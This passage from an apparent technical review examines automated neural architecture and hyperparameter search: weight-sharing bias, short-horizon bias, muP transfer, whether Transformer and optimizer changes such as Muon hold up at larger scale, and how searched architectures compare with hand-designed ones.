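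ENAS found its image-classification cells in 11.5 hours on one GPU. Pham and colleagues put the NASNet search at 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours, roughly 3,000 times as many, though the two searches used different chips. They claim only that ENAS reduces GPU-hours by a factor of more than 1,000. The resulting ENAS network had an error rate of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65% for a NASNet network of similar size. Pham and colleagues attribute the gap to the final step, because the NASNet search trained many finalists properly before choosing one.

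"Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing" (ENAS) also tested whether its search did better than random choice. A randomly chosen pair of cells reached 6.77% error, against 3.54% for the ENAS cells under the same training. But this was only one random pair, and the best of several would have been a fairer comparison.

The main weakness of weight sharing is that one set of weights has to work in every candidate network. The cell search covered about 10^11 networks, and a filter shared by all of them may suit the best one badly. A candidate's score then depends partly on how well it works with shared weights. *How Does Supernet Help in Neural Architecture Search?* (2020) reports that this produces a consistent bias, including a preference for big models. More seeds would not remove this bias, because it would affect every run in the same direction. Weight sharing did better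 in search spaces where bigger models really were better.

This matters more in some search spaces than in others. According to *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (2021), supernet accuracy correlated only weakly with final performance in two of three standard search spaces, and the correlation in the third was 0.52. But even a mediocre ranking can be useful. *How Does Supernet Help in Neural Architecture Search?* covers five search spaces, and weight sharing clearly beat random search in those where the correlation exceeded 0.4.

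A more recent test used transformers that predict clinical outcomes from hospital records. For each task, *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (2026) compares the supernet's ranking of 150 architectures with their ranking after separate training. The supernet's ranking was informative overall, but its accuracy varied by task. The search copied each candidate's weights from the supernet and then fine-tuned them, so it avoided the compute-heavy pretraining but still required some training for every candidate.

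### Cutting every run short

Unlike successive halving, which gives at least one candidate a full run, a truncated search stops every candidate early or updates the design after each short stretch of training. Truncation is tempting when the outer loop adjusts learning rates or a learned optimizer, because the outer loop may need thousands of updates and each would otherwise require a full run.

Short runs favour designs that improve results quickly. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, traced this problem to the shape of the loss. The loss can resemble a valley that curves, for example, 1,000 times more sharply across than along its floor. Each batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights jitter from side to side. A small learning rate reduces the jitter and lowers the loss immediately, but it also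 slows progress along the floor.

Suppose the learning rate is either 1 or 0.1, the curvature across the valley is 1, and the curvature along it is 0.001. At each step, the remaining distance along the floor shrinks by a fraction equal to the learning rate times 0.001. After 100 steps, training has covered about 10% of the distance at the larger rate and 1% at the smaller one. The squared jitter is about 19 times smaller at the smaller rate, so that rate will have the lower loss in a 100-step test unless the starting point is very far away. After 20,000 steps, training has covered 86% of the distance at the smaller rate and nearly all of it at the larger one. The larger rate can then be reduced at the end to remove the jitter.

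Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated loss with 1,000 dimensions. After 250 steps, the loss was 63.86 with a learning-rate schedule that minimized it one step ahead, and 4.25 with a schedule chosen for the whole run. They then tuned schedules for a small digit classifier over horizons of 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule tuned over 100 steps left a training loss over 1,000 times higher than the one tuned over 20,000. The differences in classification error were much smaller, but the 100-step schedule still left the network badly undertrained.

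The bias needs both noisy gradients and uneven curvature, so Wu and colleagues suggest that large batches or update rules that even out the curvature might reduce it. They tried to remove the noise from the outer loop's tests by running each learning rate on a single repeated batch, but the outer loop then chose rates so large that training became unstable. They also warn that a weak outer loop can hide the problem by failing to find the learning rate that scores best on its short test, in which case improving the search would make the trained models worse.

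If the outer loop applies ordinary evolution strategies to one short stretch of a run at a time, it measures each random change to the design only by what happens in that stretch. A higher learning rate that hurts now but helps 1,000 steps later is therefore scored as harmful. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) presents a way to update the design after short stretches without this bias.

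The persistent version trains N copies of the model, and each copy keeps its weights from one stretch to the next. At the start of a stretch, every copy i receives a new random change to the design. The outer loop then estimates the slope as

slope ≈ (1 / Nσ²) × Σ ξᵢ Lᵢ

where σ is the typical size of the random changes, Lᵢ is copy i's loss over the latest stretch, and ξᵢ is the sum of all the random changes that copy i has received since its run began. Using the sum lets a late loss count for or against an early change. Truncated evolution strategies use only the latest change in place of ξᵢ, and that is where their bias comes from.

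In one experiment, Vicol and colleagues meta-trained a learned optimizer on runs of 1,000 steps and updated it every four steps, which allows 250 updates in the time of one full run. The persistent method reached lower losses and gave more consistent results than the truncated one. When they tuned a learning-rate schedule for 5,000-step runs, the persistent method found good settings with stretches of 10 steps, while the truncated method settled on poor ones even with stretches of 100.

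However, the extra updates are noisier. In a test on a small language model, dividing the run into more stretches reduced the noise at first, but the noise then grew in proportion to the number of stretches. More copies reduce the noise but use more compute. On a simulated swimming task, the persistent method needed only slightly fewer steps in total than evolution strategies on full runs. The weights in each copy also come partly from older versions of the design, which can skew the outer loop's updates if the design changes quickly. The method also corrects only for cutting a run into pieces. If the whole run lasts 1,000 steps and the target run lasts a million, the outer loop still gets no information about the steps after the first 1,000.

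### Tuning a narrow copy of the model

Another option is to shrink the model, but the best settings change with its size. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained simple image classifiers whose layers were between 256 and 8,192 units wide. The best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten over that range, and the narrowest network's best rate performed very badly in the widest one.

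This happens because each unit in a wider layer adds up more inputs. At the start of training the weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum over n inputs grows only like √n. Training then moves the weights in a coordinated way, and the effects of these changes add up in proportion to n. Adam, a common update rule, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, so doubling the width roughly doubles the effect of a step on the next layer.

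The maximal update parameterization, or muP, adjusts the starting weights and learning rates layer by layer so that a training step has about the same effect at any width. With the Adam optimizer, muP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the width, so a network 32 times wider gets a rate 32 times smaller in those layers. The researcher tunes one overall multiplier on a narrow model and copies it to the wide one.

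Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results for GPT-3 at that size, though the two may have differed in ways other than tuning. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the target run. If each small run had used as much text as the target run, it would have taken about 0.6% as much compute, so 7% would have covered around twelve runs. In a second case, tuning a 13-million-weight model for a 350-million-weight language model took as much compute as one full training run of the larger model, so the saving depends heavily on the target's size.

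Yang and colleagues acknowledged from the start that the method does not transfer settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Later experiments suggest that weight decay also affects whether the learning rate transfers. In the standard form, the shrinkage per step is the learning rate times a decay coefficient, so when muP lowers the learning rate for a wide model, it also weakens the decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports poor transfer on longer runs with the standard form, and good transfer when the decay doesn't depend on the learning rate. It concludes that for most of training, this independent decay, rather than muP, keeps models of different widths learning alike.

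Researchers don't agree on how to set weight decay. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) finds that the best value is inversely proportional to model width. Its experiments also support using muP to set the learning rate, since the best rate at width 256 stayed close to optimal up to width 2,048. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists three conflicting published rules for weight decay. Two of them lower it as models grow, although in other experiments larger models benefited from more.

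*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) corrects the learning rate for training length by dividing it by the cube root of the increase in length, so a run eight times as long needs half the rate. By contrast, Yang and colleagues had found in experiments on transformers that settings carried over to longer runs. With muP and the length correction together, researchers can set the learning rate for a large, long run from a small, short one. They can't use either rule to tell whether a new architecture or training method that does better in small runs will also do better in large ones.

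### Dividing a budget between proposing and tuning

When an outer loop proposes whole programs, each program may need its own tuning, and every test spent on tuning leaves less of the budget for new proposals. Gallego's system runs about 100 tests per proposal, which would be too many for most searches where each test is a training run.

*MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) sets a much tighter limit. It uses a language model to rewrite algorithms for analysing cosmological data. In one mode, it tunes each new parameter once, with up to, for example, ten tests, and then freezes it. Most later proposals inherit these values and need tests only for the parameters they add. At ten tests each, 50 proposals would need at most 500 tests, instead of 5,000. However, a frozen value can become wrong when the rest of the program changes, and the language model must then remove the parameter and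 add it again to have it retuned. For the final results, the team instead used differentiable programs, which let them tune many parameters by following gradients.

How much tuning is worth doing also depends on the proposer. Gallego found that the inner optimizer improved results by around 10 to 20% with a simple language-model loop, but only 5 to 10% with a stronger one that already guessed better numbers. He also warns that a stronger inner optimizer overfits the score more easily. His safeguards are to average the score over several cases and to check the winner once on a test that the search never used.

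An inner loop can use less compute if it predicts scores instead of measuring them. *EVODUET* (Jeong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) added an inner loop that looks for useful web pages before a language model proposes its next program. Testing a program for every page would have taken a lot of compute, so the language model predicts the score that each page would lead to. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, these predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the actual scores. Across 21 tasks, adding the inner loop increased how much of the gap to the best known result the search closed, from 74.1% to 78.0% with that model and from 61.3% to 82.3% with Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash.

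With the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the share fell by 14.4 percentage points. The same model had gained 10.3 points on a larger set of tasks when Jeong and colleagues gave it good documents directly, so part of its problem seems to be deciding what to search for. It also ignored or wrongly implemented the retrieved methods in 26% of the revisions they inspected. This inner loop searched for information instead of tuning parameters, so the result does not show that parameter tuning would do the same harm.

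A search can also adjust how it allocates its budget as it runs. The system in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits each line of search for its progress relative to the budget it used. If two steps each raise the score by 0.03 but one uses six times as much budget, that step earns less credit. As the budget runs down, the system penalizes high-budget steps more and explores less. In 13 of 16 combinations of task and language model, it matched the best rival's final result with at most half the budget. However, that budget covers only calls to the language model, not the tests, which would usually account for most of the compute in a search whose tests are training runs.

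## Do improvements found in small runs hold in large ones?

Proxy runs save compute, but the laboratory gets its return only in the target run. Suppose the target run takes compute C with the old method, and an improvement has an efficiency gain of g at that size. The new method reaches the same result with C/g, so it saves

C × (1 − 1/g)

A gain of 1.4 saves 29% of the run's compute, and a gain of 1.1 saves 9%. If the search used 5% of C, either gain saves more compute than the search used, but a gain of 1.05 saves only 4.8% and doesn't. The formula doesn't include the gain measured in the proxy runs. The net saving depends on transfer, which is how much of an improvement remains when it is applied to larger models or other tasks.

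Even measuring g is difficult, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* cites estimates that a language model's loss falls roughly as C^−0.05. At that rate, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about 40% in compute, so a slightly mistuned baseline can make a useless change look like a large gain.

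### Changes to the Transformer

The standard reference on transfer is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, a 2021 Google study by Narang, Chung and colleagues. They rebuilt dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one codebase, using a baseline with 223 million parameters. Each version trained on about 34 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), almost always with the same hyperparameters. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were small adjustments, such as a different activation function, or made the model bigger or slower, or came from the codebase the team was using.

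Errors in reimplementing the techniques are an unlikely explanation. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied said it was correct. Poor tuning is harder to rule out, although the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, one of the disappointing designs, and none matched the baseline. But the main comparison used models of roughly the same size, so it tested whether improvements transfer between codebases and tasks, not from small models to large ones.

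In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer changes and two model sizes. They tested 19 changes (the paper's count of 20 includes the baseline). They trained each version at 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and compared average accuracy on 12 downstream tasks, such as answering science questions. Six changes looked better than the baseline, six were worse, and seven were indistinguishable from it given the noise between seeds.

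With 19 tests at the 5% level, there is about a 62% chance of at least one false result. The team therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Two of the six improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant. The team then tested 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. The table shows the results for seven.

| Change | What it alters | Points above or below baseline, 1.2B | Points above or below baseline, 3B |
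|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | sets weak attention weights to zero | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| HybridNorm | where the network rescales its signals | +0.7 | training failed |
| QK-Norm | rescales the inputs to attention | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | the same, plus another activation function | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| AttnRes | how layers pass on their outputs | −6.1 | −6.7 |
| SSMax | sharpens attention as the text gets longer | −6.2 | training failed |
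| Sigmoid Attention | scores each earlier word independently | −16.1 | −18.0 |

HybridNorm failed at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000, so bad luck is an unlikely cause. Zhao and colleagues blame a weakness that its arrangement is known to have in deep networks, since the larger model had 28 layers and the smaller one 24.

The paper's evidence on size is more encouraging than its title suggests. Most changes failed to transfer from their original papers to a common recipe. But all seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters still beat the baseline, and the two clear failures that finished still lost to it. All these comparisons use a single 3B baseline run, so an unusually poor run would have made every change look better. However, even the smallest gain, 0.9 points, was over four times the standard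 deviation between seeds at 1.2 billion parameters. The ranking of the winners was much less stable. Softpick fell from first place to sixth, while QK-Norm with GeGLU rose from seventh to first. At these sizes, the smaller runs seem to have predicted fairly well whether a change would help, but poorly which change would help most.

The results also depend on what the search measures. Sigmoid Attention's validation loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its accuracy fell by 16 points. SSMax's loss was 3.0% above the baseline's, and its accuracy fell by 6 points. AttnRes's accuracy fell by about as much as SSMax's, but its loss was 13% above the baseline's. A search that ranked candidates by loss would probably still have rejected Sigmoid Attention and SSMax, because offsetting a 2–3% rise in loss takes a lot of compute. But loss would have been a poor guide to how harmful they were,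 and the search would have ranked AttnRes far below Sigmoid Attention even though AttnRes's accuracy was ten points higher.

Zhao and colleagues chose the changes to cover several categories, so the failure rate doesn't describe published ideas in general. They also didn't tune any method separately. For example, a lower learning rate might have made HybridNorm work.

### Does Muon's advantage fade?

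Researchers have compared a few optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, over a much wider range of sizes. The usual baseline, AdamW, is a version of Adam with weight decay and sets the step for each weight separately. The main alternative, Muon, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and evens out each update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. SOAP, another alternative, also uses the matrix structure.

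Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimizers with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer by changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no further change helped. They did this in six settings, retuned only the most sensitive hyperparameters in six more, and extrapolated their values to the largest model. To measure each optimizer's gain over AdamW, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

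Tuning the baseline removed much of the advantage that earlier papers had reported. Several of those papers had used a learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, and changing it alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The speedups of Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon averaged 67.0 on ten downstream tasks and AdamW averaged 67.2. A fitted curve predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but the team trained no model larger than 1.2 billion.

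The decline may come partly from how settings are adjusted as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* reports a steady gain of about 1.4 for Muon and SOAP between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using muP and a width-based rule for weight decay. With a scaling rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's gain at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings against a full sweep at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, so errors in Muon's settings could have exaggerated the decline.

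Some of the same researchers later found a way to keep more of the gain. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) fix the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update, which weight decay otherwise controls only indirectly. At 1.2 billion parameters, plain Muon still had a gain of about 1.1, while the modified version reached 1.2 to 1.3, with larger gains in longer runs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the modified version finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers picked the settings for both runs by hand.

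*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW in much larger runs at Nvidia. The runs used two mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token. One had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion parameters, 8 billion active, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each run took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 35 times as much as the largest runs in the first Wen study. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on both models.

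The downstream results were less consistent. With the same batch size, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 82.5 on mathematics with Muon and 79.7 with AdamW, and the coding averages were equal. On the larger model, where Muon's batches were twice as large as AdamW's, Muon led in coding by 63.5 to 59.0 but trailed in mathematics by 80.8 to 84.0. Muon's advantage in loss holds well beyond 1.2 billion parameters, but these results don't show whether its efficiency gain is closer to 1.1 or 1.4. They also don't directly test the forecast for 7 billion parameters, which assumed a dense model and much less data per parameter.

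Developers have used variants of Muon to train frontier models, including Kimi K2 (mentioned by Wen and colleagues) and DeepSeek-V4 (mentioned in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, 2026). These models show that the method works at that scale, but not how much more compute AdamW would have needed.

Most of the comparisons above count tokens, but Muon does more calculation per step than AdamW. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested both optimizers on models that generate images or video. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps at every size from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. But in the part of training that the paper highlights, AdamW reached the same losses in less time. Khona and colleagues wrote a distributed version of the optimizers to hide part of this overhead.

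Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower task, can also reverse the ranking. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that AdamW did better than Muon after fine-tuning once the models had seen enough data in the first round. Larger models reached this point with fewer tokens per parameter. A loop that scores only the loss at the end of the first round would not detect the reversal.

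### Gains that grow with scale

Some improvements become more valuable in larger runs. Suppose the old method's reducible loss, the part that more training can remove, falls as C^−p and the new method's falls as C^−q. Setting the two losses equal gives

efficiency gain ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

where C is the compute that the old method uses. If p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If p is 0.08 and q is 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.2, so it becomes 16 times larger when compute rises a millionfold. A method that needs twice as much compute as its rival in the small run would then need only an eighth as much in the large one.

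Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that much of past progress came from changes of this kind. They started from an estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual innovations from a small Transformer, they found that most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Together, the innovations they tested, including the Transformer itself, made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the recurrent network common before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

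They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the gap widened with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical large run in 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352. Moving from "Kaplan" to "Chinchilla" scaling, which trains a smaller model on more data for the same compute, contributed another factor of 3.7. The other improvements in their reconstruction, including one taken from the literature, contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, they measured each change's share on a logarithmic scale. The switch to Transformers and the change in scaling, whose gains both depend on scale, together account for 88% of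 the total.

The evidence for the factor of 352 is thin. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the fitted exponents grows large when extrapolated over so many orders of magnitude. The two changes still accounted for most of the total when the team varied the gap between the exponents by 25% up or down. But researchers have spent far more effort on scaling Transformers than LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The reconstruction also leaves a factor of 6.5 of the original 22,000 unexplained, some of which could come from better data.

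### Two opposite errors

A search that relies on small runs can promote a change whose benefit later shrinks or disappears, or reject one that would have helped in the target run. HybridNorm is a clear case of false promotion, and Muon would be a milder one if its gain does shrink. Laboratories can catch false promotions by testing the promoted changes in a larger run, but false rejections are harder to notice because the search normally never retests the changes it rejected.

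The Transformer did better even among the small models in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, so a search using small runs would have underestimated it but kept it. The switch to Transformers therefore doesn't quite show that researchers relying on small runs would reject important changes. The team raises the possibility of algorithms that do worse in small runs and better in large ones, but doesn't demonstrate one.

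HyperConnections, which carries information between layers along several channels, may be an example. Its inventors reported benefits in a very large mixture-of-experts model, but in the Tencent tests it lost 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters and failed to train at 3 billion. However, Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version, so model size may not explain the difference.

A search that scores candidates by training time could reject Muon. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 18 and 34 million parameters on a single chip. Muon had a lower average loss than AdamW for the same amount of data, but AdamW's average was 3–7% lower for the same training time, because Muon's weight updates took more than half the time of each run. The researchers warn against extending the timing result to larger models or better-optimized code,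 since both can change the share of time spent on updates.

Failed training runs are also ambiguous, because the method may have a flaw that can be fixed. When Khona and colleagues trained a model with 621 million parameters using the original SOAP, the loss oscillated and then settled. At 8 billion parameters, training broke down. The researchers traced the problem to outdated gradient statistics and changed the calculation, which made SOAP slightly better than Muon. An outer loop that rejected every candidate whose training failed would have rejected SOAP. HybridNorm may need a similar repair.

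### Testing on a ladder of sizes

To see whether a gain grows or fades, a laboratory can test each change at several sizes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a ladder, with models from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters below a target model with 23 billion active parameters. The developers first fit the baseline's loss at the different sizes to

L = aC^b + c

where b is negative and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. If a changed model reaches loss L, the curve gives the compute that the baseline would need for the same loss:

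C_base = ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

A change's efficiency gain on a rung is C_base divided by the compute that the changed model used. Suppose one change has gains of 1.30, 1.20 and 1.10 on three successive rungs, and another has 0.95, 1.05 and 1.15. A test on the smallest rung alone would pick the first change, but the second would be better on the next rung if both trends continued. The Beam developers found that a change in efficiency had to exceed 5% to be distinguishable from noise, so their ladder could detect both trends but not much weaker ones.

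The small runs must also resemble the target in other ways. The Beam target run repeats some of its data many times, so the developers gave the smaller models little enough data to repeat it about as often. Poor tuning can also reverse the apparent trend across model sizes. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a variant of Muon with a different weight-decay rule. Against an untuned baseline, the variant's gain looked about ten times too large and shrank with model size. Once the baseline was tuned, the small gain that remained grew with model size. This evidence comes from only three sizes, the largest with 94 million parameters.

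The top rung accounts for most of a ladder's compute. *ArchSpace* (2026) proposes testing each architecture at 10^18, 3 × 10^18, 10^19, 3 × 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP. One run per rung takes 1.44 × 10^20 FLOP in total, or about 100 hours on one H100 chip, and the top rung uses 69% of that compute. Testing four to six model sizes on every rung is more careful, but raises the total to between 400 and 600 hours.

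Reusing part of a run can save compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) keeps the learning rate constant for most of training and saves the model at eight points. A short final phase from each point, with a falling learning rate, gives results for eight amounts of data without eight full runs. The researchers discarded the two shortest runs because they fitted the scaling curve poorly, so the runs that use the least compute may not help predict the results of larger ones.

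The ArchSpace ladder takes little compute because its largest run uses only a millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP target run. Four more rungs would extend it to 10^22 FLOP and raise the total to about 10,000 H100 hours per change. That is a tiny fraction of the target run's 70 million hours, but the results would still have to be extrapolated by a factor of 10,000.

The Beam ladder ends much closer to its target. If its sizes count active parameters and the training data grow in proportion to them, a run on the 6-billion-parameter rung takes about 7% of the target run's compute. Testing fifteen changes there would use about as much compute as the target run. The developers would therefore have to eliminate most candidates on the lower rungs. The Tencent results suggest that dropping clear failures on those rungs is safer than picking a single winner.

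## Have automatically searched architectures beaten hand-designed ones?

Since 2016, searched architectures have beaten the best hand-designed ones on several benchmarks, usually by small margins and with models far below frontier size. Few of the winning designs are still in use, and people designed nearly every part of the large language models whose architectures are public. How much of a win can be credited to the search depends on what people fixed beforehand, because an outer loop can only find designs in its search space.

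### Image classifiers, 2016 to 2021

The 2016 search by Zoph and Le, which made the field famous, came close to the best hand-designed network on CIFAR-10 but did not beat it. The controller chose each layer's filters and connections. People chose which filter sizes it could use and, for the best network, where to put two pooling layers, which shrink the image. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which cut the error rate from 4.47% to 3.65%. One version of DenseNet, a hand-designed network, had an error rate of 3.74%, but another reached 3.46% with fewer parameters than Zoph and Le's network.

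The method did better on language. It designed a recurrent cell for Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. A recurrent cell is the unit that updates a network's memory after each word. A model using the new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better.

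That lead did not last. A table in Li and Talwalkar (2019), *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, lists an LSTM, a hand-designed cell from 1997, at 57.3 with 24 million parameters. A searched cell with 25 million parameters had reached 64.0. Better protection against overfitting had improved results with the LSTM by more than searching for a new cell had.

For NASNet, Zoph and colleagues used search to design only the repeated cell. They fixed the network's overall layout by hand and limited the controller to 13 operations already common in hand-designed networks. NASNet's small lead on CIFAR-10 over Shake-Shake, a hand-designed network, depended on cutout, a hand-designed technique that blanks out part of each training image. Without cutout, Shake-Shake had the lower error rate, 2.86% against NASNet's 2.97%.

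The result on ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, was stronger. NASNet classified 82.7% of images correctly, 1.2 points more than the best published hand-designed network, and used 28% less computation. A then-unpublished hand-designed network matched this accuracy but needed more computation. Among models small enough for phones, NASNet led by 3.1 points.

In 2018, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google searched the same space with evolution, which repeatedly copies a good network and changes one part at random. Their AmoebaNet reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a version with 2.8 million parameters had an error rate of 2.55%, about the same as a Shake-Shake network with 26 million. Evolution and the controller reached similar accuracy, so the search method seems to have mattered less than the search space.

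EfficientNet, which Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le published in 2019, combined a search with a simple rule for scaling. The search found a small base network. To enlarge it by φ steps, the rule multiplies

depth by 1.2^φ, width by 1.1^φ, image resolution by 1.15^φ

EfficientNet enlarges a searched network by increasing its depth, width and input resolution together. Computation grows with depth × width² × resolution², and the scaling factors are chosen so that each step roughly doubles it. The largest version reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet, matching an enlarged AmoebaNet with over eight times as many parameters. AmoebaNet was also found by automated search, so this was not a comparison with a hand-designed network. The scaling rule also improved hand-designed networks, so some of the credit belongs to the rule rather than the search.

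Two years later, Irwan Bello and colleagues, also at Google, returned to ResNet, a hand-designed network from 2015. Better training methods alone raised one version's accuracy on ImageNet from 79.0% to 82.2%. With small design changes and a new scaling rule, their networks were about as accurate as EfficientNets and trained 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's TPU chips. EfficientNets needed fewer operations, but chips carried them out less efficiently. EfficientNets and the partly searched MobileNets are still common on phones and other small devices. Most large image models now use the vision transformer, a hand-designed architecture.

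### Random search as a baseline

These results don't show whether the search methods were any good, because a random choice from a well-designed space might do as well. Li and Talwalkar tested this by drawing architectures at random and using successive halving to stop training the weakest three quarters in each round.

Earlier comparisons with random search were very weak. The ENAS paper, for example, used only one random design. DARTS is a method that turns the choice between operations into a weighted mixture and adjusts the weights using gradients. Its paper reported training only 8 random architectures on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar tried over 300 on Penn Treebank and over 700 on CIFAR-10 in their random search, using about as much compute as DARTS.

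| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error, average | CIFAR-10 error, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | not given | 2.89% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% | 2.85% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% | 2.71% |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% | 2.62% |
| Hand-designed LSTM with a richer output layer | 54.4 | none | none |

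Random search with early stopping matched ENAS on CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank, although on CIFAR-10 it did so only with the best of ten seeds. The published ENAS result on Penn Treebank may be too good, because Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce it and the same cell reached a worse perplexity, 58.6, when the DARTS team trained it with their own code. DARTS outperformed plain random search on both benchmarks.

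Random search did even better with shared weights, but a repeat on Penn Treebank with new seeds gave 56.5 instead of 55.5. This one-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between methods in the table. Li and Talwalkar also checked twelve papers that introduced new search methods at leading conferences since 2018, and found that none came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

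Much of the credit for the early successes therefore belongs to the people who designed the search spaces. Zoph and colleagues had likewise found with NASNet that random search was only slightly worse than their controller. But a random search that trains 700 networks is still an outer loop. The experiment shows that clever ways of proposing candidates added little, but not whether trying many candidates is worthwhile. On Penn Treebank, the hand-designed LSTM in the last row beat every searched cell. The best hand-designed image networks also had lower error rates than the random-search networks, but they used about 26 million parameters, compared with two to four million.

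### Transformers and basic operations

The Evolved Transformer (2019), by David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le, started its search from the hand-designed Transformer. The architecture it found translated better than the original at every size they tested, and the gain was largest in the smallest model, which had about 7 million parameters. When Narang and colleagues rebuilt it for their 2021 comparison of Transformer changes, its pre-training loss was no better than the baseline's, and developers of large models did not adopt it.

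Primer (So et al., 2021) searched over small programs instead of ready-made blocks, again starting from a Transformer. Most of the gain came from two changes the search found. One adds a short convolution inside attention, and the other squares the output of ReLU, the standard activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer needed a third of the training compute to match a Transformer's ability to learn a task from one example. Squared ReLU is one of the few searched components that later entered large language models.

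AutoML-Zero (Real et al., 2020) gave the search far less to start from. Each candidate was a program with three initially empty functions, for setting up memory, predicting and learning. An evolutionary search filled them with basic mathematical operations and rediscovered linear models trained by gradient descent, then small neural networks. The best program it found distinguished between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in shrunken images with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a standard two-layer network.

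AutoML-Zero's rediscovery is impressive, but it ended at roughly the methods of the 1980s with a few later refinements. None of the algorithms it found is in common use. Good programs in this space can be as rare as one in 10^12, so a blind search may need about 10^12 tests to find one. This was feasible for AutoML-Zero because each test took a fraction of a second. At one GPU-hour per test, 10^12 tests would take over 100 million years on a single GPU.

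### Searches led by language models

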